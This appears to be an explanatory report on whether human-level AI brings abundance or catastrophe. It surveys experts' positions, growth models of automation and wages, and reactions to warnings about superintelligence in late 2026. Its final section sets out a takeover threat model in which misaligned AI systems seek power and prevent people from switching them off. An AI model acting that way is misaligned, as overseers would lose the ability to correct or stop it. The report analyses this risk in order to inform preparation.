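# Abundance or catastrophe from human-level AI: the evidence, and the case for preparing

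## The question and the main answers to it

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly every task people do, cognitive and (with robots) physical, about as cheaply and reliably as they do. Several large companies are trying to build it. People who think the companies might succeed disagree about what would come next. Some expect unprecedented prosperity and others expect human extinction, while many economists expect effects more like those of electricity, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. The practical question is what governments and researchers should do now, while nobody knows who is right.

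Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for roughly this idea, but their definitions differ. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines AGI as systems that can compete with people on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task. Neither definition includes physical work such as laying bricks or lifting a patient out of bed. A claim that AGI has arrived could therefore be true under one of these definitions even if human-level AI, in the sense above, has not arrived. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people in virtually every domain.

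Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system that was superb at biology but useless at everything else might transform the world without being human-level, and regulation and slow adoption might keep a human-level system from doing so for a long time.

Abundance here means a rise in output, health and knowledge far above the historical trend, however the benefits are distributed. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. By this definition, people could survive a catastrophe and even live comfortably after it.

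### A question with an "if" in it

Whether human-level AI will arrive and what it would do if it did are different questions, and people run them together constantly. A little arithmetic shows the trouble. The total chance of an AI catastrophe is

P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival) + P(no arrival) × P(catastrophe, given no arrival).

Two people can give almost the same overall probability of an AI catastrophe while disagreeing about how likely human-level AI is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person sees a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Another sees a 90% chance that it arrives by then, but expects it to go well, with only a 3% chance of catastrophe. Their overall probabilities are 3% and 2.7%, so they would seem to agree in a survey that asked only for that figure.

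The last term in the formula isn't zero either. 80,000 Hours notes that even an AI that excelled only at biotechnology research could make it easier to develop dangerous pathogens.

Much of the apparent disagreement between economists and AI researchers is about whether AGI will arrive. O'Neill and colleagues took five studies, with outcomes ranging from an "intelligence explosion" to human extinction, and plotted the path of world income per person that each implied. The paths differ widely, in their view largely because AI researchers anticipate AGI while economists, with a few notable exceptions, do not. The low estimates also considered only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4, released in 2023. An economist who forecasts a few extra percent of output over a decade and a computer scientist who forecasts an explosion may therefore not be contradicting each other.

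*From AI boom to economic bust*, a commentary from Oxford in The Korea Times, dismisses both the "fantasists" and the "doomsters". It argues that AI could mainly boost manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies. Doubling productivity in those sectors would therefore raise total output by only 20%, while care work, construction and hospitality would change little. That may well be right about the next few years. But human-level AI could, by definition, do care work and construction, so the argument doesn't address what would happen if such AI were built.

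RAND, the American policy research institute, modelled two scenarios and stated that neither was a prediction. In "Agent World", artificial general intelligence (AGI) emerges, while in "Tool World", narrow AI systems make people more productive.

### Four outcomes, and how they connect

"Abundance or catastrophe" sounds like a coin toss. There are at least four places where a world with human-level AI could end up:

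1. Shared abundance: output, health and knowledge rise far above trend and most people benefit.
2. Unshared abundance: the same rise happens, but the gains go to whoever owns the AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, expects this under present arrangements; O'Neill and colleagues quote him as saying that AI "will make a few people much richer and most people poorer".
3. Catastrophe: humanity dies out or permanently loses control. The cause might be misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, or misuse, meaning that people deliberately use AI to do harm.
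4. Little change from trend: AI turns out to be one more technology that keeps living standards rising at about the rate they have risen before.

One of these outcomes can follow another. A decade of little change could come before any of the others, because firms take time to adopt new technology. Unshared abundance could become shared if governments tax and redistribute, or it could turn into catastrophe if the owners of AI stop needing anyone else's work or consent. Abundance can also make catastrophe easier to bring about. 80,000 Hours argues that AI systems would have a better chance of mobilising the resources to disempower people if people had already deployed them in crucial roles in the economy. Only catastrophe rules out a later change to another outcome, because it is permanent by definition. Ten prosperous years after the arrival of human-level AI would therefore not settle which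 answer is right.

A deeper reason the choice isn't clean is that the worlds in which AI raises living standards most are also the worlds in which it is most dangerous. An AI that can compress decades of drug discovery into a year can presumably do something similar for weapons, and an AI that can run companies without help can also act against their owners. In models by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, the same technology brings both faster growth and the chance of extinction. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a similar view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that AI could bring great good and great ill, "much like the human mind itself".

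If AI is weak, neither the hopes nor the fears will amount to much. If it is strong, anyone who expects the cures but dismisses the danger needs a further argument, perhaps that alignment will prove easy or that defences will keep pace with attacks. Anyone who expects the danger but no benefit along the way needs a further argument too. Capability affects both benefit and danger, but it is only one of the things that determine risk. Two societies with equally powerful AI could face quite different odds if one tested it more carefully.

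### The Dallas Fed's chart

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the whole range of possible outcomes on one graph. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* plots American GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and four possible paths to 2050.

An orange line continues the historical trend of about 1.9% a year, which has held through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. A green line just above it adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. A red line, which shoots upwards, shows a "benign" singularity. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In this scenario, machines improve at an accelerating rate until they can produce everything and scarcity ends. A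 purple line, labelled extinction, drops to zero.

The orange and green lines nearly coincide. Growth of 1.9% a year for 26 years makes income about 63% higher, and an extra 0.3 points of annual growth for a decade raises that income by roughly another 3%, or a few thousand dollars a person. Wynne and Derr took the 0.3 from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5. If they had used the median, income in 2050 would be about 16% above trend, which is large by the standards of economic policy but would still be too small to see next to the red line.

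Wynne and Derr preferred the green line and wrote that there was little empirical evidence to justify putting much weight on either extreme. The chart still circulated in policy and investment circles, according to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that the two extreme lines had no model, regression or even spreadsheet behind them. He is right, although Wynne and Derr did call those lines hypothetical. The lines illustrate what people claim but are not evidence for those claims.

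The vertical axis, GDP per person, is a bigger problem. If everyone died, GDP per person would be undefined because the population would be zero, though machines might go on producing a great deal. It could also keep rising for years after people had permanently lost control of AI. Because it is an average, it doesn't show who gets the money. It can identify one of the four outcomes, little change from trend, but it is a poor guide to the other three.

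### Who thinks what

Several positions recur. Amodei expects immense benefits and thinks it is a mistake to ask for "the" probability of disaster, because the risk depends heavily on what AI developers and their governments choose to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, take the most pessimistic view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology". Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, expects small gains over the coming decade and thinks firms are developing the wrong kind of AI.

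In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that the world will face a series of "grand challenges" in quick succession, including the rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space. Institutions would have to handle these much faster than they were built to.

| Position | In one sentence | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance if managed well | The benefits will be enormous, and the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. | Amodei |
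| Extinction by default | If anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone. | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Normal technology | AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people can keep control of it. | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Modest gains, misdirected technology | AI will add little to output over the next decade, and firms are aiming it at replacing workers when it could make them more useful. | Acemoglu |
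| Many challenges at once | Very fast progress will force a crowd of momentous decisions on institutions too slow to make them well. | MacAskill and Moorhouse, for Forethought |

These five answers don't all address the same question. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, as the "if" in their title shows, so a reader could accept their whole argument and still doubt that anyone will build the AI they describe this century. Acemoglu's estimate covers a decade of AI roughly like today's, so it could be exactly right and still give us no information about human-level AI. Amodei and Yudkowsky do disagree directly about whether careful work can make very powerful systems safe.

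Many informed people do not fit any row of the table. One is Rosenfeld, who helps direct grants on catastrophic risk at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, he told his family in April 2026 that he did not know whether the results would be very good, very bad or somewhere in between. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are over-confident and guesses that humanity will more likely than not avoid the worst, but he still regards the risk as probably greater than any other problem humanity faces. He also warned that his expectation of rapid transformation was a minority view.

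### The warnings of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a statement on X that began "Superintelligence is arriving." As TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which each AI does the research that produces a better one, or a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He also criticized as lazy the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left. He wrote that a good future was possible but probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path".

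Wang was reacting to a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced it two days earlier. In *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Wang as calling the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison.

Responses to the post varied. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician whom Common Dreams quoted at length, broadly agreed with the post but noted that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to intervene. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," and saw the danger in the people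 who control the software. Wang's employer had taken a different view in August. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, recalls an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg found it "surprising" that AI developers' talk was so "filled with doom" and proposed to deliver superintelligence to everyone.

Wang's statement has some value as evidence because he sees unreleased systems. But he also sells them, and an executive may gain by making his product sound powerful. The proof he pointed to is about whether superintelligence is coming. He supported his view on whether people could control it only by saying what he found hard to imagine.

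Within days, rival laboratories went further and were more specific. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

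In late 2026, AI systems are extraordinarily good at many things but still fall short of humans at too many others to count as human-level. The Riemann proof has passed several important computer checks, and The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a Scientific American report that independent mathematicians think it almost certainly valid. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* quotes a post in which Musk declares that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Yet Wang, who is not a sceptic, still lists gaps in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", which make up a large part of most people's jobs. AI is further behind at physical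 work, and 80,000 Hours describes today's robots as very rudimentary, though improving.

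## How full automation could raise growth, and who would gain

Economists usually study automation by treating production as a list of tasks and asking which ones people do and which ones machines do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of the iPhone. People have to design, make, advertise and sell it, and deal with the customers, and failing at any one of these steps can spoil the rest. Automation means machines take over some of the steps, as combine harvesters took over threshing. With human-level AI, machines could take over nearly all of them.

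Joseph Zeira built a simple model of this process in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones later used it to think about AI. In Zeira's model, workers do a task until somebody automates it, and from then on capital (machines, buildings and software) does it instead. Later models add that a firm won't use the machine until it is cheaper than the worker. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) conclude that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because the machine and the worker cost the same at that moment. The gain comes over the following years, as machines improve faster than people do.

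Jones and Tonetti estimate that American machines have been getting better at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than American workers have at theirs. They also estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while everything else improved as it did, about 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital) would have disappeared.

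### Why unlimited software would not make anyone very rich

If machines did some tasks for free, how much richer people became would depend on how easily one task can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, tasks can't replace one another at all, so a factory with a million wheels and 400 car bodies can make only 400 cars. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of any one task would make total output unlimited too. Zeira's model has σ equal to 1. If σ is between 0 and 1, tasks can replace one another a little, but every task is essential. The tasks that machines can't yet do, which economists call weak links, then limit total output, however cheap the others become.

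The size of the effect takes only a few lines to derive. Write Y₁, Y₂ and so on for the amount of each task that gets done, and Y for total output. Leaving out the weights that make some tasks more important than others, the standard formula is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

When σ is below 1 the exponents are negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as the task becomes unlimited. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that task's share of total costs. Now suppose that tasks with a combined cost share s become free and unlimited. Their terms vanish, a fraction 1−s of the sum remains, and solving for Y shows that output has multiplied by

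(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

So far, the people who used to do those tasks have simply gone home. Suppose instead that they move to the remaining tasks, and that labour is the only input those tasks need. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1−s) times as much labour, output rises in the same proportion, and the full multiple becomes

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

These are the results for four values of s. They are an illustration of how the formula behaves, not a forecast.

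| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiplies by (σ = 0) | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and Jones calculates that infinite software would make the country "just 2% richer". This figure assumes that nobody changes jobs and that σ is 0.5. The gain is also small under other assumptions. It would be about 4% if σ stayed at 0.5 but programmers all found equally valuable work elsewhere, and less than 1% if nobody changed jobs and σ were 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

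Jones and Tonetti then consider a much larger case, in which AI does the cognitive half of all work with infinite productivity. Workers receive about two thirds of American GDP, so that half accounts for about a third of it. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%, but this again assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they could do whatever work the rest of the economy needed, the gain would be about 78% at the same σ. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, and electricians also need vans and tools, so the gain in such an economy would probably lie between the two.

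The bottom rows of the table apply to human-level AI, which by definition can do nearly every task. Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by as much as going from zero to 90% did, and going from 99% to 99.9% would multiply it by the same factor again. So weak links are a strong reason to expect modest effects from AI that does a third or a half of the work, but a much weaker reason if AI does nearly all of it. The size of the effect depends heavily on how much work remains, and nobody knows how small that remainder would be.

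"Free" is also an exaggeration, because machines need energy, chips and land. Timothy Taylor, who manages the journal that published Jones's essay, writes on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026), that AI can supply endless entertainment channels but can't create land. If land counts as an input, even an economy with no human workers has a weak link.

The best-known evidence that σ is below 1 comes from computers. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) pointed out that computers' share of American GDP had fallen from about 3% to 2% over 25 years while computers spread everywhere. When something becomes far cheaper and people still spend a smaller share of their income on it, they are evidently not using it to replace everything else. Jones drew the same conclusion, that σ is below 1, in slides for the Hoover Institution (2025).

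A reader could fairly find this argument persuasive about computers but less so about human-level AI. As Jones writes, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. That decision was the weak link, and human-level AI would be able to make it.

### When machines do the research

AI could raise growth by doing existing tasks more cheaply, and it might also produce new ideas. Once somebody has invented a better algorithm, any number of people can use it, whereas a firm has to buy a million computers to equip a million workers. Income per person therefore depends in the long run on the total number of ideas, which until now have come from people.

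A standard equation for this is

Ȧ = θ S^λ A^(1−β).

A is the stock of ideas, Ȧ is the amount researchers add to it each year, S is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much discoveries increase with the number of researchers, and it is below 1 if they often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

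Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, θ S^λ / A^β. With human researchers, the top and bottom of this fraction can grow at the same pace, which keeps progress steady. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, that steady rate is λn/β. Doubling n would double the rate of progress, but progress wouldn't speed up while n stayed constant.

Now let AI do the research, and suppose that better ideas make AI better, so that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). There are then three cases:

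- If λ is greater than β, every discovery raises the growth rate, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.
- If they are equal, growth is steady without any additional people.
- If λ is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and growth fades.

The equation would stop describing anything real before it reached infinity, because some physical limit would intervene, but growth could become extremely fast first. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Under this equation, it would do so only if λ exceeds β.

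Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how strong the loop is now. They find that for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research (λ/β in the notation above), the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities.

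Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that training a model to a given standard takes about a third of the computing it took the year before. The number of researchers and experimental chips used to achieve this has also roughly tripled each year, so each tripling of efficiency has taken about three times the research effort of the one before. For AI to sustain its own progress, the better models that come from one tripling must provide the extra effort needed for the next.

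Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. By their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about seven points. If each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, seven points roughly triple research effort and the loop sustains itself. They estimate from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them that each point has recently added about 9%. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

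The answer depends heavily on a number that nobody outside the AI laboratories knows well. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If that figure were right and research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and AI would already have crossed it. But the threshold would be higher than 15% if research inputs are growing much faster than threefold, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the Cunningham group call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

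Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose that training a model requires two steps and AI can speed up only one of them. As that step becomes nearly instantaneous, the other takes up almost all the time, and speeding up the first any further hardly helps. Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, chip software running at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for reasons like these.

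Another reason fast AI progress might not bring fast economic growth is that AI could become excellent at the checkable tasks that improve algorithms but remain mediocre at many others, such as repairing plumbing. The research loop could then run very fast without bringing abundance, because the tasks AI does poorly would still limit growth. However, a laboratory's growing revenue can pay for more chips, which speeds up its research even if the wider economy has barely changed.

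Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, emphasise both this kind of financial feedback and the benefits that one research field brings to another. Better software helps chip designers, whose chips help software researchers, and a richer economy can fund both. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and just 5% of research elsewhere, growth goes to infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as task automation advances fast enough, which is a big condition and roughly what other economists are arguing about.

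### From a tenth of a point to infinity

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to infinite income. Most of the difference comes from how much of the work each economist assumes AI will do.

Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gives the lowest well-known estimate of how much AI will raise productivity growth, less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the savings on each. He assumes that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile in less than a quarter of those within ten years, which puts the share under 5%. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year. Both estimates are for the next decade and do not cover human-level AI.

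Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures with the same model. In both, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business since 1950. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, all machines improve as fast as computers have, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

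A single number, Φ, summarises the strength of all the feedback. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. It is about 2.06 in the computer-speed future and 0.95 in the future that continues the past. Even a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth will eventually climb to 19% a year, though only after a very long wait. At 0.90, the same formula gives a long-run rate of 9%. Small measurement errors can therefore greatly change forecasts for the distant future while barely affecting those for the next few decades.

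Weak links slow growth even in the fast case. A simplified equation with the same Φ and starting growth rate reaches infinity in 23 years, while the full model takes about 40 because a shrinking group of tasks continues to limit the others.

Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last tasks left to people: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If historical trends continue, income follows nearly the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years, so GDP might not reveal which one is happening during that time.

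The historical measurements are also open to doubt. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the gap between how fast machines and people improve in American business would shrink from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. It is plausible on other grounds that machines improve much faster than people, but the number used in the simulation depends heavily on ChatGPT's account of the last century.

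Their results have also changed as they revised the paper. In February, Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised the finding as possible explosive growth "with a 75-year delay". The March draft includes the fast future, in which the explosion comes within 40 years of the starting date. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says an earlier version's figure, that output would be just 4% higher by 2040, is a good illustration of why people at AI companies find economists baffling. He thinks the disagreement is largely about how seriously to take bottlenecks.

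In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts Jones's model but disagrees with him about when capable robots will arrive. He expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and reads Jones's slow calibration as implying the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference explains nearly all of their disagreement about growth. His date may be too early, but the arrival of such robots, or their absence, could show whose timeline is closer.

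In a 2023 review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu consider what would happen if AI could replace human labour across the board. A firm could copy such an AI whenever it could afford another computer, whereas a human worker takes about twenty years to raise. An economy could therefore use its extra output to make more workers, who would produce still more. They conclude that explosive growth, about ten times the recent rate, is plausible, but that high confidence in it isn't warranted. Their reasons for doubt include regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation.

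Korinek and Suh ask whether the complexity of human work has a limit. They imagine ranking every task from simple to complex, with computers gradually automating tasks further up the list. People will never run out of work if the list is endless and enough of the work lies far up it, but if the list has an end, machines will eventually be able to do every task. Their scenarios include full automation within 20 years and within five.

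Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains no growth model, but he lists limits on the value of extra intelligence that resemble weak links: the speed at which cells grow, data that nobody has collected, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing better experiments, and so guesses that it could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. An economist who accepted his whole list might still give a much lower number, because the essay doesn't estimate how much each limit slows progress.

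| Work | Answer | What drives it | Does AI do nearly all tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth for a decade | AI is worth using in fewer than 5% of tasks | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, history continues | Income 13% above trend in 2060 | Machines improve at their past pace | Not for many decades |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer speed | Infinite income before 2060 | All machines improve as computers have | Yes, by the time growth explodes |
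| Davidson and colleagues | Infinite growth within six years | Research fields reinforce one another | No: all software research, 5% of other research |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth ten times as fast is plausible | Firms can copy AI workers | Yes |
| Korinek and Suh | Wages may keep rising or collapse | Whether human tasks have a limit of complexity | Yes in some scenarios, no in others |
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of biology in five to ten | AI finds ways around most obstacles | Nearly all cognitive tasks, but not physical ones |

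Ruan (2026) reviews the same literature in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* and calls such projections "radically assumption-sensitive". The sharpest conflict in the table is between Jones and Tonetti's slow projection and Davidson and colleagues' fast one, because the latter requires so little automation outside software.

These calculations show what follows from an economist's assumptions, but they don't test the assumptions. They are useful because people are often wrong about what follows. Without the weak-link formula, people might naturally suppose that infinite software meant infinite wealth. But algebra can't establish that σ is 0.3, or that it would stay there when machines could do things no machine has ever done. All the data come from a world in which people did the tasks that machines didn't. A model fitted to that world can't show what would happen if no such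 tasks remained, and it can't justify the assumption that some always will.

GDP also leaves out a good deal. Taylor suggests that the most valuable result of AI might be several more decades of healthy life for people now alive, which would show up in GDP only indirectly. Abundance, as defined earlier, includes health and knowledge, so the world could reach it with modest economic growth.

Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reported in July 2026 that Jones and Korinek had both joined Anthropic. The March draft by Jones and Tonetti lists Jones at Stanford, and its finding of slower growth does little to promote AI. Still, two of the most prominent economists in this field now work for a company whose chief executive wrote one of the field's most optimistic essays. The article quotes an expert named Kinder, who calls it a loss to the public if such recruits can't speak freely. Jones also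 co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*.

### Who gets the money

In the models, as machines take over more work, wages could rise for a long time and then collapse, rather than fall steadily.

Wages may peak just before machines can do all the work, then fall sharply. In the weak-link illustration, if machines do 90% of the work for free, all the income goes to the people who do the other 10%. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, total output and the average wage are both 100 times higher than without automation. If machines do 99% of the work, both are 10,000 times higher. But if machines can also do the last 1%, no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. If a robot can do somebody's job for $4 an hour,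 that person can earn about $4 an hour.

A smaller version of this already happens in individual jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones observes that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists also do other work, which becomes more valuable when AI helps them read scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since driving is nearly the whole job and a self-driving car can do it.

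In Korinek and Suh's models, wages can fall before the last task is automated. When machines take over some tasks, the displaced workers move into the remaining ones, which pushes wages down. Investment in machines and buildings pushes wages up by making workers in those remaining tasks more productive. If automation outpaces investment, wages fall while plenty of human work remains. This can't happen in the illustration, because machine work there is free and unlimited from the start.

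Their models also allow for a better outcome, in which wages and the returns to capital could both rise for a time because AI speeds up innovation as well as replacing labour. But as output grows, people bid up the price of resources in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, and a larger share of the gains goes to the owners of those resources.

In the 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo considers the economy after AGI has arrived. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or doing science, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work, perhaps because using computers for it isn't worthwhile. Growth then depends on how fast computing power expands. A person's wage settles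 at the value of the computing needed to replace them, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

A shrinking share of GDP doesn't have to make workers poor. They now receive about two thirds of GDP. If the economy became 100 times larger and their share fell to 2%, total wages would still be about three times what they are today. The paper's title is still accurate, because if everybody in Restrepo's model stopped working, growth would continue much as before. Workers who threatened to strike would therefore have very little bargaining power.

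In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the division of income depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes and owners of capital receive 100% of income. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, capital's share falls towards zero, because machine work becomes so plentiful that it sells for almost nothing. Workers then receive nearly all income, but growth slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5% a year.

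Some of those tasks might stay human because people want them to. Jones points out that his phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, yet chess has never been more popular, because people enjoy watching other people play. He expects the same of music and sport, and in a paper with Tonetti he adds looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. It is hard to say how far this goes. Many people would pay more for a human nurse, but fewer would do so for a human tax accountant, and if a robot surgeon had half the death rate, most patients would probably choose the robot.

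In all these models, the economy as a whole can become richer, so the only difficulty is sharing the gains. But in the simulations in *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, a boom can give way to a long decline, so that better technology eventually leaves the economy poorer.

In the model, the harm comes from lower saving. Smart machines need software, so programmers do well at first. But software doesn't wear out as physical machines do, and as it accumulates, firms need fewer programmers to write more of it, so wages fall. Young workers then save less, and because their savings pay for the next generation's machines and buildings, the stock of capital shrinks. Eventually the loss of capital outweighs the benefit of better software.

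This result depends on who does the saving. If the owners of the software reinvested their profits instead of spending them in retirement, the economy needn't shrink. Jones and Tonetti make the opposite assumption, that the economy invests a fixed 20% of its output every year, whoever receives the income, so falling wages can't reduce investment in their model. This assumption matters just as much and is easier to overlook. Their model can't show that automation must make a country richer, because it assumes part of that conclusion.

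Jones is fairly relaxed about distribution. He says that a world in which AI has replaced most jobs would have an enormous GDP, and that rich countries already redistribute a good deal of income. He rightly calls the sharing a question of political economy, but political systems have failed people before. Labour is the main thing many people have to sell. If nearly all income came from machines, people who owned no shares or land would depend on the generosity of others or on a government willing to tax the owners.

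## How the same systems could cause a catastrophe

The growth models assume that people will own the machines and decide what to do with them. Arguments that the same machines could cause a catastrophe either drop that assumption or focus on which people would make the decisions.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers by cause into misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risks, which come from the way AI changes economies and governments and may do harm without anybody intending it. The paper counts the concentration of power as systemic. This report treats a deliberate seizure of power and a slow drift as separate routes, because only the seizure has culprits. Together with misuse and misalignment, that makes four routes.

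Grey and Segerie also call a disaster catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but civilisation can eventually rebuild, and existential if civilisation can't. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its people. Some of the routes below lead fairly easily to a disaster that terrible, but making it permanent would take a further step.

### Misaligned systems that nobody can stop

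1. Developers build AI systems that can plan and act in the world better than people can.
2. Training leaves some of these systems with goals that the developers did not intend, and the developers fail to notice or correct this.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so the systems try to gain it and to prevent people from switching them off.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. People permanently lose control of their future, and perhaps their lives.

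The third step doesn't require malice or a survival instinct, because a system will usually achieve less of its goal, whatever that is, if somebody turns it off.

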